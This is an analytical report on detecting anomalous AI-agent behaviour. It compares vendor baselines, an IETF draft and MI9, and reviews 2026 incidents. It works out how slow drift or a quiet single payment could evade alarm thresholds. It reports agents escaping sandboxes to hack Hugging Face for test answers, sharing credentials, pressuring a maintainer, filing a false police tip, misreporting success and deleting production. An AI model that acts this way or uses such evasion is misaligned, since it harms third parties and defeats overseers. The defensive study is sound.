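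In Google's example, a finance team's agent has tools for finding and reading shared files, sending email and deleting drafts. The team has written one rule, which lets the agent send quarterly results only to company addresses until they are public. The check allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. In another case, the agent reads a document with hidden text telling it to delete some drafts. No rule forbids deletion, but the user never asked for it, so the check blocks the call.

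Because the judge reviews every proposed call, it can catch a violation even if the call doesn't look unusual. At the refund shop, it could stop the $250 refund before it was paid. But the judge needs the facts on which a policy depends. Google advises customers to include those facts, such as the date of the earnings release, in the agent's instructions. The refund policy would similarly need a reliable record of approvals.

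Google also warns that the verdicts may vary and recommends a trial period in which the tool records its decisions without enforcing them. Even a small error rate matters when the judge examines every call. If a legitimate session has 20 calls and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 9.5% of such sessions will have at least one call blocked.

A third Google service needs no baseline of the agent's normal work because it looks for known signs of attack. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists malicious programs, attempts to break out of the agent's isolated environment, and reverse shells, which give an outsider remote control of a machine.

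The security company Exabeam describes a similar mixture for agents on Google's platform. Its product reports violations, such as a private access key in a prompt, and departures from history, such as an agent's first use of a tool. It also checks whether the agent runs on an approved version of the model. One alarm combines two references by applying a rule to each prompt and then looking for an unusual rise in the number blocked. This would reveal a sudden attack on an agent. But an agent whose prompts have always been blocked often would look normal on that measure, so the operator still needs to review individual violations.

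### Amazon's guidance on baselines

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives more specific advice about own-history references in *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*. It recommends building a baseline from two to four weeks of data for each agent, including how often the agent chooses each tool, completes a task or passes a case to a person. AWS then recommends updating the baseline on a rolling basis, with weekly windows for agents that are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

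For costs, AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. It also suggests initial limits based on multiples of normal use:

- five times the session average for tokens in a reasoning loop
- three times the baseline rate for tool calls
- twice the historical average for the cost of a workflow with several agents

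AWS offers these numbers as practical guidance and reports no tests of them. If a measurement follows a bell curve, about 4.6% of ordinary days lie at least two standard deviations from the mean. A company tracking one measurement for each of 21 agents would therefore get almost one false warning a day.

Two weeks is also a short period for estimating a standard deviation. If daily values are independent and follow a bell curve, an estimate from 14 days has a typical error of about 20%. A threshold meant to be three standard deviations from the mean could therefore easily be only 2.4 away, where ordinary days actually trigger about six times as many alarms. Four weeks of data reduce the typical error to about 14%, but still leave out most holidays and quarter-ends.

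Limits set at a multiple of the usual value don't account for how much a measurement normally varies. For the refund agent, three times the usual count is 120 refunds, which is 16 standard deviations above the mean and more than the specification allows. But an agent that passes an average of two cases a day to a person will pass on six or more, at least three times its average, about once every 60 days by chance if the cases arise independently.

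AWS's advice on rolling updates conflicts with its aim of catching gradual changes that fixed thresholds may miss, such as a slow rise in the rate of cases passed to people. If the baseline comes from a rolling window, it rises along with the rate. Amazon's CloudWatch Anomaly Detection, the tool that AWS recommends, also adapts to trends, so it may treat a continued climb as normal. AWS suggests a separate monitor on the bill to catch gradual increases in cost, but that would miss a change that doesn't raise the bill, such as a refund agent that gradually stops checking for fraud.

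### Agent Event Behaviour Analysis

The Agent Event Behaviour Analysis draft proposes keeping two baselines to solve this problem. Sharif, its only author, published the current version in August 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft is not an adopted standard, expires after six months unless Sharif renews it, and contains no test results.

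The proposed monitor receives a signed record of every action. Each record carries a sequence number and a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so a missing or altered record breaks the chain. The signatures show who produced a record, but not whether it is true. The draft allows the agent to sign its own records, but an attacker who controls the agent could then sign false ones. It would be safer for the software that runs the agent to sign them, as long as the attacker does not control that software too.

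The monitor compares these records with four kinds of reference.

The monitor uses two baselines from the agent's own history, a short-term one covering a rolling 24-hour window and a long-term one covering 90 days. It must measure deviations from both, and it treats a significant difference between the two baselines as a sign of poisoning.

With **signed peer groups**, a recognised authority signs a list of the agents in each group, along with the group's purpose and the dates the list is valid. An agent therefore cannot claim to belong to a group with looser standards, and an attacker cannot fill a group with new agents unless the authority approves them. The signature does not protect against a fault that all the peers share.

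**Signed deployment events.** The operator's systems must record and sign every change to an agent's code, model or other components. An abrupt change in behaviour raises an alarm if no signed event precedes it. This would help the refund shop distinguish a planned update from tampering. But the operator can unknowingly install and sign an update that contains a malicious component, and a gradual change in behaviour doesn't trigger the alarm.

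Some detection rules are specifications in the usual sense, such as the rule that an agent must not give a helper agent more authority than it has. Others, such as an alarm for a spike in payments, still depend on a baseline.

The monitor scores each event between 0 and 1 by combining four measurements: the rate of events, the mix of event types, the choice of tool and agreement with the peer group. Implementers choose the weights. With equal weights, an event that differed completely from the peer group but looked normal on the other three measurements would score only 0.25, so an operator would need a separate alarm for the peer comparison.

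One extreme day could also make the monitor less sensitive for as long as it remained in the baseline period, because a score of 1 stands for the largest deviation seen during that period. If the refund agent reached ten standard deviations on a holiday in the baseline, a later deviation of five might score only 0.5.

### The payment example

Sharif illustrates the design with an online shopping agent. Its payments are typically around $40, and 95% of them go through Stripe. It normally produces eight events a minute, 40% of which are payments. An attacker then plants a prompt that makes the agent repeatedly try, for 30 seconds, to send $5,000 through a different payment system to a recipient it has never paid.

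The monitor detects that this agent rarely uses the payment system and that the recipient is new. There are 15 events in 30 seconds, all of them payments. The combined score exceeds the alarm level, so the monitor recommends suspending the agent.

This attack is easy to detect because it is unusual in many ways at once. If all 15 payments went through before the suspension, the loss would be $75,000. A quieter attacker could send a single $5,000 payment through Stripe, which would leave the rate and the mix of events almost unchanged. The main remaining clue would be the new recipient. To detect it, the draft suggests the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each recipient's share of payments. But if shares are counted by number of payments, one payment to a new recipient among a thousand barely changes the index.

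The amount would be the obvious clue, since $5,000 is 125 times the typical payment. None of the steps in Sharif's example uses it, and the draft's minimum list of baseline measurements omits it, though implementers may add it. A rule requiring approval for any payment above $500 to a new recipient would also stop the quiet attack, and it would stop the original attack at the first payment.

### Testing the two-baseline defence

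The draft calls the 24-hour baseline a "rolling window" and the 90-day one a "reference window", but does not specify whether the reference window also moves. The answer determines whether the defence works against a patient attacker.

Suppose that it does move, and that the agent's behaviour drifts by c standard deviations a day. Once the drift has lasted 90 days, the average of the long window lies about 45 days behind the present, so the difference between the two baselines settles at about

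45c.

The draft does not specify how large a difference counts as significant. If the threshold is three standard deviations, the alarm does not trigger when 45c is less than 3, so it misses a steady daily drift c of less than about 0.067 standard deviations. A drift just below that limit adds up to about 24 standard deviations in a year.

The table compares this with the windows AWS recommends, assuming they move forward every day. The figures are based on a steady drift, with no random variation and the standard deviation fixed at its original value.

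| Reference | Gap once the drift fills the window | Fastest silent drift, in standard deviations a day | Total after a year, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-day rolling window | 4 days' change | 0.75 | 274 |
| 30-day rolling window | 15.5 days' change | 0.19 | 71 |
| 90-day rolling window against 24 hours | about 45 days' change | 0.067 | 24 |
| 90-day fixed reference | Keeps growing | None | Alarm well before then, unless the drift is below 0.008 a day |

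The long window does help detect the refund agent's original climb of 0.1 standard deviations a day, which the 30-day window never flagged. With 90 approved days before the climb, the two-baseline comparison would raise an alarm on day 38, at 59 refunds a day, while a fixed reference would raise one on day 30.

An attacker who knew the settings could slow the climb in daily refunds to just under one every three days. If daily counts didn't vary randomly, the agent would then go from 40 refunds a day to about 160 in a year without triggering this alarm. Random variation would often trigger the alarm at that rate, so a careful attacker would go more slowly. At half that rate, random variation would trigger the alarm about one day in 15, and the drift would still reach 12 standard deviations in a year.

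The assumption about the standard deviation favours the defence. In the draft, each baseline record has its own standard deviation. If the monitor uses the one from the moving 90-day window, the climb inflates it, as it did for the 30-day window. Once the climb fills the window, an alarm set at three standard deviations does not go off, however fast the climb is.

Sharif recommends keeping the alarm levels secret from agents and varying them at random. This makes an attack harder to plan, but a cautious attack is still possible. If the level varied between two and four standard deviations, a drift just below 0.044 standard deviations a day would stay under the lowest level and add up to about 16 in a year.

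The draft's other references cover part of the gap. If only one refund agent raises its daily refunds at the limiting speed, its peer score reaches three after about 60 days, when it issues 60 refunds a day. If all 21 agents do so together, neither the peer comparison nor the check for abrupt changes would detect it. The written limit of 100 refunds a day would stop them after about 180 days. For behaviour with no written limit, such as the choice of which customers to believe, the operator would need a long-term baseline that does not update automatically.

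### MI9 and changes of goal

A fixed baseline must still be updated when the agent's work changes. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), most of them at the bank Barclays, propose in *MI9* to tie the baseline to the agent's goal. They argue that an agent may properly behave differently when its goal changes, while a change in behaviour under the same goal is more suspicious.

MI9 therefore keeps a separate baseline for each goal. At the refund shop, handling ordinary requests and handling a recall of faulty kettles would be different goals, so 90 refunds a day could be normal during the recall and anomalous at other times. When the agent declares a new goal, MI9 adopts a new baseline only if that goal fits the agent's behaviour and outside information. It keeps monitoring for attempts to manipulate the goal.

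To compare the agent's mix of actions with the baseline, MI9 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a baseline mix P and a recent mix Q, with M as the average of the two, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Suppose the refund agent's calls are normally 50% order look-ups, 40% policy checks and 10% refunds, and later become 50%, 20% and 30%. The divergence is only about 0.06, although the number of policy checks per refund has fallen from four to less than one. The operator would have to set the threshold from the agent's normal variation, because the size of the number alone reveals little.

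MI9 uses sliding windows and adjusts its thresholds to past variation. How well it detects slow change depends on whether each goal's baseline slides along with the recent data. If the baseline stays fixed, a gradual rise under an unchanged goal eventually stands out. A sliding baseline would rise too, so the change would not stand out.

The declared goal is also a weak point, because a hijacked agent can change its goal and behaviour together. For example, it could declare that it is clearing a backlog of complaints and then approve every refund, so that its behaviour matches its goal. Only outside information, such as a manager's instruction to clear the backlog, could show whether the change was legitimate. Each new goal also starts with little data, so MI9 borrows a baseline from a similar goal or begins with cautious thresholds, which may cause more false alarms.

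MI9 also includes specifications, such as a rule that a bank transfer needs a manager's approval within 60 seconds. If the transfer took effect immediately, this rule would detect a missing approval only after the money had gone. Responses to a violation range from closer monitoring to moving the agent into an isolated environment where its actions have no real effect. A drift alarm by itself leads to closer monitoring or a review of permissions, because unusual behaviour may be legitimate.

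Wang and colleagues tested the whole MI9 framework on 1,033 artificial scenarios. Language models wrote the scenarios, produced the monitoring logs and judged the results. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools. The reported false positive rate was 0.0121%, but the researchers calculated it as a share of all detections, so it does not measure how often MI9 would flag a normal session. Because the overall scores combine all six parts of the framework, they are not evidence that the rule for adopting baselines works.

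### Who approves a new baseline

These designs give different parties the power to decide that an agent's new behaviour is normal.

| Design | What can justify a new normal | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| AWS guidance | The passage of time | The rolling window |
| Sharif's draft | A signed deployment event, for an abrupt change | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Wang and colleagues' MI9 | A new goal that matches the new behaviour | The framework |
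| Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor | A new set of approved runs | Staff |

AWS recommends that people review behavioural anomalies, but the baseline keeps moving during the review. Suppose the refund agent jumps permanently from 40 refunds a day to 60, and the standard deviation stays at 5. The alarm lasts two days with a seven-day window and eight days with a 30-day window. A reviewer who returns from a two-week holiday would find that the monitor now treats 60 refunds a day as normal.

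In Sharif's draft, a signature on a deployment event proves that an authorised system made the change, but not that anyone looked at how the agent behaved afterwards. The draft requires operators to preserve long-term baselines but sets no procedure for approving a new baseline after a legitimate update.

Human approval can also miss gradual drift if each decision considers only the latest change. If staff approve a new baseline every month and accept any shift of less than three standard deviations, the agent could move by almost 36 standard deviations in a year, more than the moving 90-day window would allow. Comparing each proposed baseline with the first approved one as well as the current one would show the total shift.

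In a safer procedure for the refund shop, someone other than the agent would have to record a reason before the behaviour changed, such as a software update or a manager's decision to give the agent more work. The old baseline would stay in force while staff checked a sample of the new sessions against the refund policy. If they approved the change, the monitor would compute a new baseline from the sessions after it and keep the old one for comparison. If behaviour changed for no recorded reason, the alarm would continue until someone found out why.

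If the shop updated its 21 agents every week and reviewed each agent separately, staff would have to approve 1,092 baselines a year. A single review of each update for all the agents would reduce that to 52, but a mistake in one review would change the definition of normal for every agent.

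## Incident reports, surveys and expert interviews

Incident reports describe faults that nobody planned, including how long they went unnoticed and how they were found. Most experiments instead measure how quickly a monitor reacts to a fault that the researchers chose. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published such incident reports in 2026. The incidents below happened during tests or other internal work, often with some of the usual safeguards turned off, so they are not typical of agents in ordinary use.

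### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test.

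Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions. Staff found evidence of a link to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began. The flagged requests came from agent activity inside OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the intrusion, so the discovery depended partly on luck.

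OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared internal service, and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep (a search for open connections on other machines). Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI took the service offline, made changes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

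The monitor raised an alarm in June, but the staff did not stop the test in response. Port sweeps are common in hacking tests, so the staff may have compared the behaviour with what such agents usually do. The rule that the test had to stay inside its environment would have given them more reason to stop it.

OpenAI's later search of its training records also found slow change. During one training run for the main model involved, agents probed systems outside their task at an increasing rate. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted messages would have missed that rise. Comparing each version of the model with the one just before it might also have missed the change, whereas comparing each version with a fixed early one would have made it easier to see.

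OpenAI's products include an optional reviewer model that checks an agent's riskier tool calls before they run, but the tests did not use it. OpenAI later applied the reviewer to recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. These runs were already known to be bad, so the result doesn't show how often the reviewer would interrupt legitimate work.

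### AISI's hacking test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test across 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

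Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a rate of nine in 43 runs for its Mythos 5 model. The tenth run was one of AISI's 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The behaviour went unnoticed for up to three days. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. AISI was not monitoring the test itself in real time, so an agent that behaved just as badly without using Tor might have continued for longer.

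AISI judged the agents against the intended scope of the test but had not told them what it was. It had not told them to avoid manipulating people, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent believe it could solve the task only by exceeding the scope. A monitor given the same instructions as the agents would therefore have lacked the most important rule. AISI now plans monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test, which will require a written scope.

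### Anthropic's test logs

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups further cases into four categories. In these, the company's model, Claude, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around data restrictions, and avoided limits on one of its own tools. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in its earlier security incidents.

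ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a made-up account of seeing someone who matched a description. The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators.

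Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it in its own test logs.

The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. Evaluators might disagree about whether a false witness statement was destructive, and therefore about whether the model had broken a listed rule. Anthropic included the case because the model should not have submitted the form, a broader standard than the instructions set.

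*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. One occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. In all four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An agent that attacks a target in such a test may appear to be following its instructions, so a monitor would have needed separate information about the network to recognise that the target was real.

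### Which references would have helped

The last column of the table is an inference from the published accounts, because nobody has tested these references on the incidents.

| Incident | Time before discovery | Reference used to judge it | Other references that might have flagged it (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9 days | Specification: stay inside the test environment | Fixed history of network use in earlier tests; peers that stayed inside |
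| AISI's hacking test | Up to 3 days | Specification: intended scope, not fully written down | Peers, since 112 of 122 runs had no such action |
| False police tip | 72 days | Unwritten standard, broader than the instructions | Probably neither history nor peers, if submitting forms was common in these tasks |
| Unauthorised access in January | 6–8 months | Specification: no access without the owner's permission | Peers in correctly isolated tests, which would show no outside traffic |

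All three organisations used written or unwritten standards to decide that the behaviour was wrong, but this does not show that specifications are the best way to find such behaviour. The live alarms at OpenAI and AISI came from general security tools that reacted to unusual activity, and staff applied the standards afterwards. Whether those tools compared the activity with a baseline or matched it against known warning signs, they flagged behaviour that no agent-specific rule covered.

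### Agents without a history

Each run in these tests was, in effect, a new agent, so a monitor had no past behaviour to compare it with. The same problem arises in ordinary use when a system creates an agent for one job and then deletes it. In an example Pogorelec reports from a software company's security chief, AI activity on a virtual machine lasted 30 seconds. At eight events a minute, the normal rate of the shopping agent in Sharif's example, an agent active for that long would produce four events. Rath's index needs 20 interactions for a baseline, and AWS recommends at least two weeks of data.

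Short-lived agents are also hard to identify. A security team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent caused it, especially if another process started the agent. The team then cannot add the activity to the right baseline or check it against the right instructions.

An operator can use earlier runs of the same model on the same task in place of the missing history. These runs are peers that ran at different times, and many are needed before a new action is strong evidence of an anomaly. Suppose none of 43 earlier runs contacted an outside person, and the next one does. The earlier runs are still compatible with a normal contact rate of up to about 7%. With 1,000 such runs, that limit would fall to about 0.3%. A rule against contacting outsiders would apply from the first run.

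Another option is to use the start of a run as the baseline for the rest, as Hong did with simulated robots. This could detect an agent that changes its behaviour partway through. It would miss one that starts badly, and a 30-second run would leave almost nothing to monitor after the baseline.

### Copies in one test as peers

Copies of a model running side by side can be an unreliable peer group because they share the model's errors, and often the same prompt and the same faulty setup. In AISI's test, a configuration mistake could mislead the agents in several runs at once.

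The task also affects how an agent behaves. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's hacking test, 198 had never been solved by any model in its internal evaluations. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. A monitor could allow for this by comparing only runs on the same task. But if the task is impossible, all of those runs face the same pressure to cheat, so cheating may look normal among them.

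The copies also influenced each other directly. OpenAI's agents passed on credentials and techniques, so one agent's discovery could change what many others did. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A median is still a usable reference when a minority of peers behave badly, but if bad behaviour spreads between peers, it may reach the majority.

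In AISI's case, 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs had no unsanctioned action, so a comparison between runs could have singled out the other nine if the monitor recorded contact with outside people and projects. Since most runs would have had a count of zero, the peer comparison would in practice have become a rule that flags any outside contact.

### Incidents that nobody found

Published incidents include only those that somebody found and chose to disclose. Anthropic's searches illustrate how much the number found depends on where people look. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and staff found the January incident only while gathering material for METR, an independent research group.

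Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic discovered the false police tip 19 days after publishing that result. It considers the tip less severe, so the result still holds, but the wider search did not produce a complete list of misbehaviour. The filter would also have excluded any harmful run without signs of internet access.

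Measured delays have a similar bias. An incident from July that takes a year to surface cannot appear in a report published that October, and an incident that nobody ever finds has no measured delay. The average delay in published reports is therefore probably too short.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the incident at OpenAI's request but covered only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the alarm on 19 July, so the account of how OpenAI missed and then found the problem comes mainly from OpenAI.

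Examining a whole set of sessions gives a better estimate of how common bad behaviour is. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. In these cases, agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it.

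That is roughly 170 sessions for each behaviour, and few would have become public incidents. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. But if an agent misbehaves in one session in 50, a baseline built from several hundred of its own unchecked sessions will almost certainly include some of that misbehaviour.

### Abnormal AI's survey

Abnormal AI, a company that sells behavioural monitoring, asked security professionals how effectively their organisations could establish and maintain baselines for AI agents. Pogorelec reported in November 2026 that nearly half answered "not at all effective" and about 40% answered "very" or "extremely" effective, so few can have chosen an answer in between.

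The split may mainly reflect which organisations had set up a baseline. About half of respondents reported having baselines for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. The published percentages do not show whether those without baselines for agents were also the ones who rated themselves ineffective.

Respondents' confidence is also a poor measure of how well their organisations detect unusual behaviour. About 72% said their organisations were better prepared to detect it from non-human identities (the accounts that software uses) than from people. Yet fewer had baselines for agents and service accounts than for user sign-ins. A team might rate itself highly because it has no way to notice the incidents it misses.

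The weight of these figures depends on how many people answered and how Abnormal AI recruited them. A result of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points in a random sample of 100, and about three in a random sample of 1,000. Neither margin accounts for biased recruitment or wording. The company also has a commercial interest in reporting that baselines are important and difficult. The survey is reasonable evidence that security teams disagree about their ability to monitor agents, but weak evidence of how well they monitor them.

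### Interviews with experts

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists for *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders could detect AI systems that had escaped human control. The specialists' fields included AI security, cybersecurity and open-source intelligence, which is the analysis of publicly available information. The paper does not name the participants because the interviews followed the Chatham House Rule. It presents anomaly detection as the practical way to combine the different behavioural signs.

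The interviewees considered an agent's output the most reliable behavioural sign. They recommended looking for over-thoroughness (doing far more than a task requires) and for great sophistication in pursuit of a trivial goal. They trusted timing less, and according to the paper, constant activity at an inhuman pace has low detection value because it is easy to mimic.

Both recommended signs need a reference. To flag an agent as over-thorough, a monitor needs information about how much work the task normally takes, from other agents or from a description of the task. An agent that always reads every customer record would not look over-thorough compared with its own history.

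With hindsight, the signs fit some of the July incidents well. Breaking into a company to find the answers to a test and inventing identities to solve a practice challenge are both extreme efforts for a limited goal. But a hacking test is meant to produce sophisticated attacks, so the capability itself would not have looked unusual. The false police tip was a few sentences in a web form and shows neither sign.

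Bollinger and colleagues also describe an incident from ordinary use. In December 2025, an AWS coding agent with a routine bug to fix deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The action obviously didn't match the task, but an alarm based on that mismatch would have come too late unless it could stop the deletion. A rule requiring approval for such deletions would apply before the agent could act.

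Interviewees also described a problem that none of the three references addresses directly. As agents prove useful, people review their output less critically and gradually let them make decisions that nobody intended to hand over. The agents' behaviour may not change, so an operator would have to monitor the reviewers too, for example by tracking how often they approve an agent's requests and how long they spend on each one.

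These judgements come from 14 people and concern detection from outside, often without access to an agent's private logs. The paper appeared in June, before the July incidents, and describes its framework as not yet validated against real cases. A company that monitors its own agents has better data, including every tool call and instruction. But OpenAI's decision to let its test continue in June shows that better data do not help if the people reading an alarm compare it with the wrong thing.
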